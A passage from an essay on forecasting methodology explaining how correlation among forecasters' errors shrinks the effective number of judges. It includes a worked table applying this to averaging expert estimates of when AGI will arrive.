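The tournament also gives a reason not to treat low correlation as a goal in itself. Forecasters who worked in teams had less noise, less bias and more information than those who worked alone, even though they could see one another's predictions, which might have made their errors more alike. The organisers had warned them about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously. The accuracy of an average depends on each judge's error variance, σ², as well as on the effective number of judges, so talking to colleagues can be worthwhile even if it makes a group less independent. The average of twenty judges with an error variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8 has an error variance of 0.081, compared with 0.335 for twenty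 judges with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3.

A similar study of AI forecasts would need many questions. Each comparison in the geopolitical tournament used between 87 and 191, on subjects as different as bond yields and the Syrian civil war. The 2022 persuasion tournament has 38 resolved questions, and only some concern AI.

AI forecasting questions also tend to have correlated outcomes. One improvement in training can raise scores in mathematics, coding and reading at the same time, so forecasters who didn't expect it will be wrong about all three. Satopää and colleagues found that their method still worked on simulated questions that were moderately dependent, but they warn that strongly dependent events, such as economic indicators, would need a different model. The formula for judges applies to questions too. If the surprises on ten AI benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the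 ten would be worth fewer than two independent questions. The persuasion tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress on several tests at once, which suggests that they shared an error, but those misses may all reflect a single surprise.

Researchers could learn more by asking questions about different parts of AI, such as computing costs, regulation, company revenue and robotics. The resulting correlation, ρ, would be a reasonable starting point for AGI timelines. It would be a weaker guide to p(doom), because people can make independent mistakes about benchmarks and still share a mistaken assumption about whether humans could control advanced AI.

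### From 0.1 to 0.8

Until somebody measures ρ, the best an outsider can do is try several values and see which conclusions change. Suppose an outsider's own estimate for AGI is 2060 and the average of 44 researchers is 2040. She thinks she is as reliable as any one of them, with a typical error of ten years, and that her errors are unrelated to theirs. She should weight the group's average by its effective number of judges and her own estimate by one.

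| ρ | What 5 judges count as | What 44 judges count as | Limit for any number | Typical error of the 44's average | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 44 | None | 1.5 years | 2040 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 10 | 3.5 years | 2042 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 5.6 years | 2045 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 | 7.2 years | 2047 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 9.0 years | 2049 |

She should move more than halfway towards the group at every correlation in the table. Even at 0.8, the group is worth slightly more than one person as reliable as she is, so she would be wrong to dismiss it as an echo chamber. But the correlation determines whether she ends up at 2042 or 2049, and how much it matters that there are 44 researchers rather than five. The other 39 more than double the group's value at 0.1 but add almost nothing at 0.8.

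How far she should move also depends on how independent her own view is. If she formed it from the same papers and demonstrations as the researchers, her errors may be as closely correlated with theirs as theirs are with one another. Her estimate then deserves no more weight than any of the other 44, and she should move almost all the way to 2040. A twenty-year gap would be surprising if she and the researchers shared so much, which is a reason to check whether they do. But she shouldn't become much more confident, because at a correlation of 0.8, adopting the average of all 45 estimates would reduce her typical error only from ten years to nine.
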